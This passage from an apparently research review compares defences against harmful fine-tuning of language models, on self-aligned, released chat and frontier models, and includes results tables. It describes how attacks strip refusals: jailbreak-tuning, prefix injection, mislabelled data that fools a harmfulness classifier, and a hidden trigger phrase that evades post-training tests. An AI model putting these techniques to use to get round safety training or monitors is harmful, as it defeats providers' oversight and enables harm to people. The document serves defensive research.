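| Both starting points, with and without the defence | A benefit that depends on a weak baseline | Huang and colleagues in *Booster* and *Antibody* cover the self-aligned half |
| Several alignment set sizes | A weak or overfitted checkpoint | Perin and colleagues tested LoX at two sizes, with undefended models at both; *Booster* has two sizes but an undefended model at only one |
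| Several alignment seeds | A lucky run, or settings that suit only one run | Akram and colleagues repeated one full alignment run |
| Over-refusal before the attack | Safety through blanket refusal | Bianchi and colleagues measured it, but in a study of safety training without a harmful attack |
| General ability before the attack | Damage that the customer's task later hides | *Booster* reports mathematics accuracy for Gemma-2-9B |
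| Alignment data from a second source | An advantage from matching data | Perin and colleagues aligned on HH-RLHF and tested on AdvBench, but did not compare alignment sources |

An experiment that varies the alignment set size needs an undefended model at every size. Ideally, it also keeps the number of updates the same, so that the effect of more examples isn't confused with that of longer training.

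Attacking one aligned checkpoint with three different seeds measures how much the attack varies, but not how much checkpoints from the same alignment recipe vary. *Antibody* averages most results over three random seeds, which captures variation in the alignment only if the alignment was rerun for each seed.

*Booster* includes a rough check on this variation. With $\alpha$ at zero the method reduces to plain SFT, and that run scored 31.8, against 33.7 for the SFT model in the main comparison. The gap is small enough to be due to chance in the test questions. But Booster with 5,000 harmful examples scored 8.3 in the main comparison and 4.0 in the sweep over harmful examples. With 1,000 test questions, that difference is about four standard errors, so either the runs varied or some setting changed. A defence's lead of three or four points over another could be due to a single alignment run.

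Measuring general ability before the attack can reveal possible side effects of alignment. After alignment, Gemma-2-9B scored 13.8% on school mathematics with plain SFT, 13.4% with Booster, 12.8% with RepNoise and 9.5% with Vaccine. Huang and colleagues conclude that Booster doesn't significantly hurt general reasoning. That is fair when the comparison is with plain SFT, but there is no figure for the model before alignment. After fine-tuning on school mathematics with 10% harmful data mixed in, the SFT model reached 59.5%, so the low starting scores could be due to refusals, a wrong answer format or lost ability. A test of over-refusal would help distinguish between these causes.

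The same check gives measured values of $B$. All four Gemma models scored between 0.6 and 1.5 for harmfulness before the attack. After fine-tuning on SST2 with 10% harmful data, they ranged from 11.2 for Booster to 64.3 for plain SFT. Their starting scores were too close for differences in $B$ to explain that spread.

Huang and colleagues list DecodingTrust and HH-RLHF alongside BeaverTails as datasets with both safe and harmful answers, so a second source of alignment data is easy to find. Researchers could align one model on BeaverTails and another on HH-RLHF, keep the defence's harmful data and settings the same, and attack both models with examples from DecodingTrust. If the defence kept its advantage on both models, neither matched data nor tuning to one run would convincingly explain it.

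### Can a weak baseline still rank defences?

Researchers who align their own models could reply that most papers only need to show which defence is better. If all the defences start from the same weak alignment, the weakness affects them equally, so their ranking should hold even if the size of each benefit would differ with stronger alignment.

The evidence gives this reply considerable support. On school mathematics with 20% harmful data, Lisa came first, Booster second and Vaccine third in both *Booster* and *Antibody*, although the two papers' undefended scores were 16 points apart. On SST2, Booster came first and Lisa second in both papers. Booster also beat Vaccine at every customer dataset size, whether the alignment dataset had 500 examples or 5,000.

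The ranking of defences is uninformative when the alignment is so weak, or the attack so strong, that every model fails. With 500 alignment examples and 2,500 customer examples, Vaccine scored 75.7 and Booster 71.8. With 5,000 alignment examples and the same attack, they scored 73.8 and 50.9. Someone who ran only the first experiment would conclude that the choice between them hardly matters. Very strong alignment with a mild attack can also shrink the differences, because every model then does well.

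A shared baseline is also unfair if the defences use the model's alignment in different ways. LoX, Antibody and the removable adapter of Ham and colleagues rely on safety that the model already has, so they have more of it to use when the model is well aligned. Booster gets much of its protection from its own alignment loss, so it may gain less from a better starting point. A ranking on a weakly aligned model could therefore put Booster too high.

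The order of the defences also doesn't show whether any of them is worth using. In *Booster*, alignment with the defence took more than three times as long as plain SFT. A provider might accept the extra time if the defence removed 30 points of harm but not if it removed 5, and the self-aligned half of the experiment can't show which reduction the provider would get.

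## Do defences tested on self-aligned models hold up on released chat models?

Defences that act during or after the customer's fine-tuning have kept much of their benefit on released chat models, at least when little of the customer's data is harmful. Alignment-stage defences have done worse. Booster, which does very well on self-aligned Llama-2-7B, left one chat model much less safe than plain SFT did. But it is unclear how much of this comes from the starting alignment, because the experiments also changed the model, the data or the settings.

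### The same defences on three models

In *MetaDefense*, Jiang and Pan (2025) tested several defences on the base model Llama-2-7B and on two released chat models, Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Their alignment data included 2,500 harmful prompts with refusals. They then attacked each model by fine-tuning it on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful, and scored its answers with the BeaverTails moderation model. The table gives the ASR as a percentage, averaged over three ordinary tasks (film reviews, news classification and school mathematics).

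| | Llama-2-7B | Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added safety training | 78.8 | 52.0 | 71.4 |
| Plain SFT | 38.8 | 19.5 | 33.7 |
| RepNoise | 36.3 | 21.6 | 38.8 |
| Vaccine | 25.7 | 14.1 | 20.8 |
| Booster | 3.5 | 42.2 | 31.3 |
| BackdoorAlign | 36.2 | 11.7 | 43.7 |
| PTST | 27.8 | 18.8 | 31.0 |
| MetaDefense | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In the top row, Llama-2-7B has no safety training, while the two chat models have only their developers' safety training. BackdoorAlign adds safety examples with a secret trigger to the customer's data, and the provider includes the trigger when the model is in use.

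Compared with plain SFT, Booster lowered the ASR by 35.3 points on Llama-2-7B but by only 2.4 on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and it raised the ASR by 22.7 points on Qwen. Vaccine was far more consistent, with relative reductions of 34%, 28% and 38%. Someone who tested only the base model would have chosen Booster by a wide margin, but Vaccine worked better on both chat models. Rankings of defences seem fairly stable across experiments with self-aligned models, but this one didn't hold for the chat models.

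Booster may have gone wrong on Qwen because its alignment run hardly changed the model. Qwen's average accuracy on the ordinary tasks was 79.5% without added safety training and 79.7% with Booster, while plain SFT, RepNoise and Vaccine lowered it to between 70% and 74%. Booster's ASR was also closer to that of the model without added safety training than to that of the SFT model. Booster is sensitive to its settings even on Llama-2-7B, so this could be a tuning failure, and a harmful score from before the attack would help to check. The same explanation doesn't fit Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, where Booster and plain SFT gave almost the same accuracy.

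Released chat models, like models aligned in-house, can be easy to break when undefended. Without added safety training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct reached an ASR of 71.4%, compared with 38.8% for the self-aligned Llama-2-7B. One likely reason for the gap is that the self-aligned model was trained to refuse prompts much like the test prompts, while the chat model was trained on its developer's data.

Jiang and Pan also disguised the harmful prompts during the attack and the test, using templates that the alignment data didn't contain. With prefix injection, which tells the model to begin its answer with a compliant phrase, RepNoise, Vaccine, Booster, BackdoorAlign and PTST all did worse than plain SFT on both chat models. On Qwen, the ASR was 42.5% with SFT and between 55.8% and 64.6% with these five defences. On the base model, Booster and Vaccine still helped a little. Booster lowered the ASR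 from 78.2% to 63.6%, and Vaccine lowered it to 71.0%.

Their own defence did well on all three models. It trains the model to answer the question "Is this query harmful or harmless?" and the provider asks that question before each reply. If "harmful" is the more probable answer, the user receives a stock refusal. Otherwise the model writes

$$k = \gamma \, P(\text{harmless})$$

tokens, with $\gamma$ usually set to 32, and the provider asks a similar question about the partial reply. The check repeats until the reply ends or the model judges it harmful. Across all the templates, the highest average ASR was 7.2% on Llama-2-7B, 11.1% on Qwen and 9.1% on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

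MetaDefense probably transfers well because it doesn't depend on the model's refusals surviving fine-tuning. A separate classifier that isn't fine-tuned on the customer's data did about as well. These results are therefore weak evidence about defences that try to make refusals more durable. MetaDefense also requires the provider to run the model, so it can't protect open weights. A customer who knew the detection question could upload harmful prompts labelled "harmless", but the main experiments don't include this attack.

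This is the most direct comparison of base and chat models here, but the models differ in more than their alignment. Llama-2-7B is older than the two chat models and more than twice the size of either. The base version of Llama-3.2-3B would have been a much better control.

### Defences that act later

Ham and colleagues tested eight existing defences on released chat models, with school mathematics as the ordinary task and 10% harmful data. The survey labels three of these defences non-aligned: Lisa, Antidote and Panacea. After the customer's training, Antidote switches off the neurons it identifies as harmful. Panacea changes the weights in a way meant to raise the model's loss on harmful answers. The table gives the harmful scores.

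| | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Gemma-2-9B-it | Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 75.2 | 59.1 | 72.2 |
| Lisa | 26.8 | 7.7 | 22.6 |
| Antidote | 25.3 | 5.3 | 13.0 |
| Panacea | 41.0 | 32.0 | 25.9 |

All three defences helped on all three released chat models. Lisa lowered the harmful score by 64%, 87% and 69%. For self-aligned Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned on mathematics data that was 20% harmful, *Booster* reports a 63% reduction with Lisa and *Antibody* reports 75%. Lisa's relative benefit therefore appears to carry over to released chat models, although the attacks weren't identical.

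This result depends on careful tuning of $\rho$, the strength of Lisa's penalty on weight changes. When Ham and colleagues attacked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the harmful score was 73.6 at $\rho = 0.01$, barely better than no defence, and 26.8 at $\rho = 10$. A researcher who copied a small value of $\rho$ from another experiment would have concluded that Lisa doesn't work on chat models.

The protection also weakened as the share of harmful data grew. With 50% harmful data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 80.7 without a defence and 64.0 with Lisa. Antidote averaged 49.8, with a standard deviation of 20 points across three seeds, so a single run could have made it look either effective or ineffective.

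### Aligning a chat model a second time

In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) combined the two kinds of experiment. They took Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen-3.5-9B and Qwen-3.5-4B, which their developers had already post-trained, and aligned them again on 5,000 BeaverTails prompts with safe answers. For plain SFT, they trained for three epochs at a learning rate of 5e-4. They merged the alignment adapter into the weights, then attacked the merged model with 1,000 examples, half of them harmful in the main experiments.

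The models had already learned to follow instructions and refuse some requests before the experiment, so they weren't base models. They also weren't the released models by the time of the attack, because the second alignment had changed their weights and may have replaced some of the developer's safety training. The experiment didn't also attack the released models without the extra alignment, so a provider can't learn from it how a defence performs on them.

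The second alignment made a large difference. The table shows harmful scores as percentages of 700 test prompts, with film reviews as the ordinary task.

| | Qwen-3.5-4B | Qwen-3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 43.0 | 43.4 | 55.3 |
| After the second alignment | 35.0 | 54.6 | 78.6 |
| After the attack, no defence | 54.6 | 67.0 | 91.0 |
| Vaccine | 68.8 | 60.1 | 85.1 |
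| Booster | 66.5 | 62.8 | 89.4 |
| Lisa | 48.9 | 61.2 | 88.7 |
| AsFT | 37.1 | 52.9 | 80.0 |
| Safe LoRA | 36.3 | 53.1 | 79.4 |
| Entesari and Fazlyab's method | 34.0 | 53.9 | 77.6 |

Safety training made two of the three models more harmful before any attack. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's harmfulness score rose from 55.3 to 78.6, far too much to be chance. The likely cause, as with the failed repairs in Gong and colleagues' experiments, is that many of the safe answers are harmless replies rather than refusals.

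For Llama, every defended model ended up more harmful than the model Meta released. Entesari and Fazlyab use the re-aligned model as the reference, and their method nearly matched it, scoring 77.6 against 78.6. But a provider who started with the released model would have been better off skipping the second alignment, at least until the attack.

The scores for the released models are surprisingly high. Ham and colleagues measured 19.2 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct before fine-tuning, using the same moderation model. The two models are different releases and were tested on different prompts. A difference in prompt format could also have contributed, since chat models learn to refuse prompts written in their developer's own format.

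### How the older defences fared

Vaccine and Booster did especially badly on Qwen-3.5-4B. When the task was film reviews, both were worse than no defence at every harmful ratio tested, from 5% to 50%. On the other two models, they lowered the harmful score after the main attack by 1.6 to 6.9 points.

These results don't show that Vaccine and Booster fail on chat models in general. Both used 20 epochs of alignment, as in their original papers, while the undefended model had only three. If a chat model learns from BeaverTails answers to engage with harmful requests, more epochs could do more damage whatever the loss function. Entesari and Fazlyab recognise this problem for Antibody, which also used 20 epochs, but it applies equally to Vaccine and Booster. An SFT model with 20 epochs would have been a fairer comparison. The settings copied from the original *Booster* experiments, which trained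 on refusals, also may not suit another model and dataset.

Lisa's results may be weak because Entesari and Fazlyab set $\rho$ to 0.01, the value at which Lisa gave almost no protection in Ham and colleagues' tests.

AsFT and Safe LoRA kept harm close to its level before the attack, but partly by preventing the model from learning. On school mathematics, Qwen-3.5-4B reached 63.3% accuracy without a defence, 13.8% with AsFT, 13.5% with Safe LoRA and 26.7% with Entesari and Fazlyab's method.

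### An unclear checkpoint

Alignment-stage defences also did badly when Ham and colleagues tested them, in an appendix, on a model they call only "LLaMA3-8B". The harmful scores were 57.2 for RepNoise, 58.1 for Booster and 60.9 for Vaccine, compared with 8.4 for Ham and colleagues' method.

That name would normally mean the base model, and using that model would fit their view that alignment-stage methods are hard to apply to aligned models. But the score of 8.4 comes from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and nothing in the comparison indicates a change of model.

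The three models' low accuracy on school mathematics doesn't settle whether they are base or chat models. It would be unsurprising for a base model, but a chat model can score low too. In Entesari and Fazlyab's experiments, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved only 14.0% of the problems with Vaccine and 34.2% with Booster.

The appendix gives no result for an undefended model in this comparison. If the starting model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the nearest baseline is the harm score of 75.2 from the main experiments, and the three defences lowered it by 14 to 18 points. If the starting model was the base model, the defences' benefit is unknown.

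Ham and colleagues blame the older defences' poor results on a mismatch between the provider's harmful examples, which came from a dataset called LAT, and the customer's, which came from BeaverTails. They didn't rerun those defences with matching data. A mismatch also can't explain every poor result on chat models. Jiang and Pan apparently drew the alignment and attack examples from the same source, and Booster still had ASRs of 42.2% and 31.3% on their two chat models.

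### Does starting from an aligned model make a defence robust?

A defence can fail on a chat model even if its designers built it for one. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced TAR, started from a production-aligned model and tested TAR much more widely than most defences are tested. It used 26 attacks in its biosecurity tests and 24 in its chemical-security and cybersecurity tests. The attacks varied in optimizer, learning rate, dataset and fine-tuning method, and usually lasted 500 steps.

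TAR resisted many of these attacks but, according to the paper, was less reliable against parameter-efficient methods such as LoRA and against some learning rates not used in its training. TAR trains a model against simulated attacks, so the choice of those attacks limits what the model can resist, even if it was better aligned to begin with.

In *TamperBench*, the successor to SafeTuneBed, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested TAR with stronger attacks. Their main comparison covers 21 open-weight models, including base models, chat models and five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one of which is TAR. They used the weights that each defence's developers had published, so a faulty reimplementation can't explain the results.

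They ran 40 trials of each of nine attacks on each model, varying the settings to find the best version of the attack. They measured harm with StrongREJECT, which scores each answer from 0 to 1 according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. A trial counted only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by no more than 10% in relative terms. This excluded attacks that made a model compliant but incapable.

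All 21 models, including the five defended ones, reached a harm score above 0.74 under at least one attack. Training on harmful examples written as jailbreak prompts was usually the most damaging attack. Hossain and colleagues conclude that current alignment-stage defences largely fail under this kind of search.

The result is strong evidence against relying on these defences to protect open-weight models, where an attacker can try many settings and keep the best. It is weaker evidence about fine-tuning services where the customer can't choose the training settings. It also doesn't directly contradict TAR's original tests in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, because StrongREJECT measures compliance with harmful requests in general.

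A review by Casper and colleagues, cited by Hossain and colleagues, found that defence papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but that the best defences lasted only several hundred steps when other researchers tested them. Independent attacks may therefore matter at least as much as whether the model is a base model or a chat model.

### Has any study changed only the starting alignment?

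None of these studies runs the full crossed comparison of starting points and defences, but some of them contain parts of it.

In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues compare base and post-trained models from the same families. They found possible differences in how well the two resist tampering, but in opposite directions for Llama-3 and Qwen3, so post-training doesn't seem to have one predictable effect. The base models hadn't been through in-house alignment, though, so they can't stand in for the self-aligned models in defence papers.

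Ham and colleagues attacked Llama-3-8B-Instruct and two versions of it with extra adversarial safety training, LAT and ReFAT. Without a defence, their harmful scores after the attack were 75.2, 74.0 and 74.0. With Ham and colleagues' defence, the scores were 8.4, 3.1 and 3.5. The extra training hardly changed how vulnerable the undefended model was, and the defence lowered the score by 67 to 71 points in every case. This suggests that the defence doesn't depend much on the details of the starting alignment, but all three models had been through Meta's full post-training.

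The most revealing comparison comes from Entesari and Fazlyab, who ran their own defence from two different alignments of the same models. Their method limits how many safety examples may get noticeably worse during the customer's fine-tuning:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{\ell_i(\theta) - \ell_i(\theta_0) > \tau\} \le \alpha$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the model's loss on the $i$-th safe answer, $\theta_0$ is the aligned model before the attack, and $\theta$ is the current model. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in braces holds. With the paper's settings of $\tau = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, the loss may rise by more than 0.1 on at most 5% of the examples. In practice, the method uses an upper bound on this fraction that has usable gradients, and it changes a training step only when that step would move the model too quickly towards breaking the limit.

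The two starting alignments were plain SFT and Antibody's alignment stage. The table gives the harmful scores before and after the attack, with the defence in use and film reviews as the task.

| | Qwen-3.5-4B | Qwen-3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT alignment, before | 35.0 | 54.6 | 78.6 |
| SFT alignment, after | 34.0 | 53.9 | 77.6 |
| Antibody alignment, before | 20.4 | 22.4 | 42.6 |
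| Antibody alignment, after | 37.8 | 44.4 | 63.5 |

The defence kept the harmful score within about a point of its starting value when fine-tuning began from the SFT-aligned model, but the score rose by 17 to 22 points when it began from the safer Antibody-aligned model. Results on the other two tasks were similar, with changes of no more than a point for the SFT-aligned model and rises of 12 to 22 points for the Antibody-aligned one. Testing only the SFT-aligned model would have suggested that the defence preserves safety almost completely.

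The comparison doesn't isolate one cause. Antibody's alignment used a different loss and 20 epochs instead of three, and Entesari and Fazlyab had tuned their settings on the SFT-aligned model. They also didn't attack the Antibody-aligned models without any defence, so the defence may still have prevented a larger rise.

The loss on the safety examples doesn't seem to capture all of the safety that Antibody adds. The SFT alignment came entirely from the 5,000 examples that the defence then monitors. Antibody's alignment also trains the model to refuse after a simulated attack, and some of that behaviour could disappear without much change in the monitored loss. A released chat model is probably closer to the Antibody case, since its safety comes from training that no public set of 5,000 examples reproduces.

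## How far do the findings carry over to frontier models?

A released chat model with 3 to 9 billion parameters is closer to a commercial system than a base model trained on a few thousand refusals is, but it is still far from a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time). There is good evidence that fine-tuning can also remove refusals from much larger and more heavily trained models. There is weaker evidence that this takes a similar amount of data, and hardly anyone outside the developers can test whether the same defences help.

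### Can fine-tuning remove the refusals?

The first evidence on commercial models came in 2023, when OpenAI began to let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained it on ten harmful examples at a cost of less than $0.20. They gave it 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. The share of answers rated 5, the most harmful, rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. The same ten examples raised the share for Llama-2-7B-chat from 0.3% to 50.0% after only five updates to the weights.

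Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023) found in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* that GPT-4, a stronger model than GPT-3.5 Turbo, held up no better against harmful fine-tuning. They fine-tuned it on 340 harmful examples and tested it on 59 prompts that broke OpenAI's terms of service. The original model gave harmful answers to 6.8% of the prompts and the fine-tuned one to 94.9%. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell only from 82.0% to 81.3%. They estimated that repeating the whole process would cost under $245. The fine-tuned model still refused six of 16 harder prompts when asked directly.

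Both models are now several generations old. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) attacked the most powerful models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic let customers fine-tune at the time, including GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku. Jailbreak-tuning trains a model to be especially susceptible to a particular jailbreak prompt, which is text meant to stop a model from refusing. With 100 harmful examples and three epochs, the strongest version of the attack brought every model close to the maximum harmfulness score on StrongREJECT. Of the four OpenAI models tested on MMLU, three scored about the same after jailbreak-tuning, while GPT-4.1 mini lost some ability.

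Plain harmful examples, which nearly all of the in-house experiments use, did much less damage. They raised GPT-4o's StrongREJECT score to only about 0.35 out of 1, and their effect varied more from model to model. There is good evidence that fine-tuning can remove a frontier model's refusals, but part of it comes from a stronger attack than the one used in the small experiments.

A company's most powerful fine-tunable model is also not always its most powerful model. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) described Claude 3 Haiku as Anthropic's most compact model when fine-tuning for it became generally available. The result for Anthropic therefore comes from a small model, and there is no equivalent result for its larger ones.

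The best evidence on a model with recent, extensive post-training comes from OpenAI. Before releasing gpt-oss, its researchers tested how dangerous an attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) gave gpt-oss-120b further reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying with unsafe prompts. Its refusal rate on such prompts fell to nearly 0%, even though it had been trained to reason about a safety policy. The model maintained its scores on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

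Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system, and most attackers have nothing comparable. Their result shows that the refusals can be removed, but not that a few hundred examples and ordinary SFT would be enough to remove them.

### Compliance and capability

A harmful score mostly measures whether a model complies with harmful requests. For a model with 7 billion parameters, there is usually nothing more to measure, because its answers would be little help in a serious attack. For a frontier model, it is more important to measure what the model can do once it complies.

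Wallace and colleagues tested this in biology and cybersecurity. On a set of long-form questions about creating biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. On another test, which involves finding errors in laboratory protocols, it scored below the experts even after training aimed at that skill.

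In cybersecurity, the released model had never refused the test tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Further training on hacking challenges improved its results only slightly, and the improvement could be due to chance. Most of its failures were general ones, such as managing time badly or misusing tools.

Overall, the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b performed below OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had placed below its "High" capability threshold in both areas. OpenAI reports that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach that threshold either. This finding concerns the model's capability in 2025. A more capable model that lost its refusals just as easily would be a much bigger problem, and the in-house experiments can't measure that difference in capability.

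### Does it take as much data?

Tests and judges differ between papers, so the best comparison comes from Qi and colleagues, who used the same data, test and judge for a commercial model and a small open one. The table gives the percentage of answers with the highest harmfulness rating.

| Fine-tuning data | Epochs | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7B-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 5 | 88.8 | 50.0 |
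| 50 harmful examples | 5 | 87.0 | 80.3 |
| 100 harmful examples | 5 | 91.8 | 80.0 |
| 10 identity-shifting examples | 3 | 7.3 | 54.2 |
| 10 identity-shifting examples | 10 | 87.3 | 68.2 |
| Alpaca | 1 | 31.8 | 16.1 |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 1 | 23.9 | 12.1 |

Before fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-chat both scored between 0% and 5.5%, depending on the system prompt. After fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo was more harmful than Llama in six of the seven rows, so OpenAI's safety training gave it no obvious advantage. The exception was the identity-shifting attack after three epochs, which worked on Llama but had little effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo. After ten epochs of the same attack, GPT-3.5 Turbo was the more harmful of the two.

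These comparisons between two products don't isolate the effect of safety training. Qi and colleagues trained all of Llama's weights at a learning rate they chose. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they could set only the number of epochs and couldn't see how OpenAI's system updated the model.

In *LoX*, Perin and colleagues aligned Llama-2-7B in-house, then fine-tuned it on 100 harmful examples. The resulting ASR was 63%, compared with 80.0% here for Meta's chat model. Both figures count only answers rated 5, but the prompts and judges differ, so they can't show which model was more robust. But they give no sign that Meta's far more extensive training made its model much more resistant to fine-tuning on plainly harmful data.

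The amount of training also depends on the learning rate and the number of epochs, not just the number of harmful examples. Murphy and colleagues varied all three on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using 10 to 100 harmful examples in datasets of 5,000. Under some settings, ten were enough to remove almost all refusals. Every attack did little when all three quantities were low and reached about the same maximum when all three were high, so the type of attack mattered mainly at intermediate settings.

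They didn't repeat this for the commercial models, so nobody has published a comparable curve for GPT-4.1 or Claude. Their closest test compared data that was 2% harmful with data that was entirely harmful on two Gemini models. Gemini 1.5 Flash became about 50 percentage points more harmful with the entirely harmful data. For the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash, the difference was only 10 to 20 points, probably because the 2% dataset had already brought it close to the maximum. Murphy and colleagues note that in several cases the more recent models seemed more vulnerable.

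The gpt-oss experiment can't fill this gap. Wallace and colleagues published only a high-level description of the training, partly to avoid helping attackers, and they assumed an attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing. The Qwen3-8B results also provide little evidence about reasoning, because Murphy and colleagues ran the model with its thinking mode off.

The results on benign data are less consistent. Alpaca and Dolly clearly weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals in 2023, so the effect isn't limited to small models. But when Murphy and colleagues fine-tuned the two 8-billion-parameter models on harmless data alone, the effect was small at every learning rate. Alpaca may do more damage because it trains a model to carry out instructions, whereas their harmless data was passages from books.

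### Are larger models harder to break?

The evidence suggests that larger models are less resistant to harmful fine-tuning, so results from 7-billion-parameter models may understate the danger for frontier ones. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The developers had safety-trained all eight families. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, of which up to 2% were harmful, and every model trained for five epochs with a form of LoRA.

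They measured how much each model's StrongREJECT score rose, and fitted a regression of the form

$$\Delta S = \alpha_s + \gamma_p + \beta \log N$$

where $\Delta S$ is the rise in the score, $N$ is the number of parameters, $\alpha_s$ allows for differences between model families, and $\gamma_p$ allows for the harmful ratio. A positive $\beta$ means that larger models learn more harmful behaviour from the same data. After five epochs, $\beta$ was 0.063, with a standard error of 0.020. If the logarithm is natural, a model with 70 billion parameters would gain about 0.15 more on the 0-to-1 scale than one with 7 billion from the same family. That is a real difference but a modest one, and the uncertainty is large (roughly 0.05 to 0.24).

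Because $\Delta S$ is a rise, a larger model could also have a higher value just because it was safer to begin with.

It is also unclear whether greater size makes safety training in particular more fragile. Bowen and colleagues found a similar trend when they trained the models on politically slanted news, which has little to do with refusals. This fits the simpler explanation that larger models generally learn faster. The explanation makes no difference to an attacker, but it matters for defences, because a provider could hardly slow harmful learning by making the model worse at learning in general.

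Gemma 2 was an exception, as its larger versions were less vulnerable than its smaller ones. Bowen and colleagues put the probability that this pattern was real at about 96% after five epochs. They suggest that the way Google trained the family could be responsible, or that the 2-billion-parameter version was unusually weak. Several in-house experiments use Gemma-2-9B, which researchers often choose to check whether a result generalises, but it belongs to the one family where size seems to affect vulnerability differently.

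The study varies only model size, up to 72 billion parameters. Frontier models also have more safety training than models aligned in-house for experiments, and the study doesn't test whether a model with more of this training needs more harmful data to undo its alignment. Small models therefore seem a reasonable guide to the order of magnitude, tens or hundreds of harmful examples, but not to anything more precise.

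### Do the same defences help?

Qi and colleagues tested one fine-tuning-stage defence on a commercial model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, by mixing safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues' dataset into the fine-tuning data. With 100 harmful examples and no safety examples, the harmfulness rate was 91.8%. It fell to 72.1% with 10 safety examples, 26.4% with 50, and 23.0% with 100. The defence also worked against the identity-shifting attack, where 10 safety examples reduced the rate from 87.3% to 13.0%.

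In every case the model remained less safe than it had been before fine-tuning. With Alpaca, the benefit was smaller and soon levelled off. The rate fell from 31.8% to 21.8% with 250 safety examples and was still 22.1% with 1,000. But this simple defence clearly helped on a production model, as it does on self-aligned models. A provider can apply it just by adding data to each customer's fine-tuning job, without changing the original safety training.

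Alignment-stage defences such as Vaccine and Booster are much harder to test, because only the developer can build them into a frontier model's safety training. The gpt-oss safety measures that Wallace and colleagues list don't include any method for making the weights resist further training. They mention such methods only at the end of the paper, where they say that these will probably have to be developed if open-weight models keep improving, and cite TAR, Booster and Lisa as examples. It is unclear whether any developer has applied an alignment-stage defence to a production model.

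OpenAI roughly halved the amount of material from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining data to limit the harm that fine-tuning could do. To test whether this helped, Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without this reduction, and compared it with gpt-oss. The two models scored about the same on biology tests. The reduction made no measurable difference on a frontier-scale model, but halving the data is a mild intervention, so stricter filtering could still work.

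Booster's poor results on released chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters are another reason for caution. A defence that needs new settings for each small model may well need them for a large one too, and repeating a frontier model's safety training dozens of times to find them would be expensive.

### What a fine-tuning service adds

Most in-house experiments leave out nearly everything that a fine-tuning service does apart from training. A real provider can screen the customer's data, limit the training settings, test the finished model before the customer can use it, and run a classifier on every answer. The chance that a harmful request gets through can be written as

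$$H = s \cdot c \cdot h \cdot o$$

Here $s$ is the chance that the provider accepts the data, $c$ is the chance that the finished model passes the provider's tests, $h$ is the chance that the model gives a harmful answer, and $o$ is the chance that the output classifier misses it. Each is conditional on the steps before it. The harmful score estimates $h$ and treats the other three as 1.

Suppose, for illustration, that $h$ is 0.5 and each of the three checks lets through a fifth of what reaches it. Then $H$ is 0.004, so the service would be far safer than the harmful score suggests. But customers can try more than once, and someone whose model has passed the first two checks faces only the last.

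Microsoft uses two of these checks in its Azure service. The fine-tuning job fails if the service finds harmful content above a set severity in the training data. If the job succeeds, the service tests the new model for harmful answers before making it available for deployment. OpenAI has had similar checks, which showed how a service can be safer than its model weights. When Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on partly harmful data, both models learned harmful behaviour, but OpenAI's system detected this in the finished models and disabled them. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had no such check and remained available after the same training.

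In terms of the formula, OpenAI lowered $c$ and left $h$ unchanged. This is good protection for a company that keeps its models on its own servers, but it offers none once someone else has the weights, because an attacker can leave out the checks.

The checks also have limits within a service. Qi and colleagues ran 100 plainly harmful examples through OpenAI's public moderation tool in 2023, and it flagged only 17% of the instructions and 21% of the answers. GPT-4 gave all 100 the highest harmfulness rating, so screening could already have been much better. Even perfect screening for harmful content would let Alpaca through, since it contains none.

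Tests of the finished model can miss behaviour that appears only in certain circumstances. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to respond to a hidden trigger phrase. Its harmfulness rate was 4.2% on the ordinary test prompts, close to the original model's 1.8%, but 63.3% when the prompts included the trigger.

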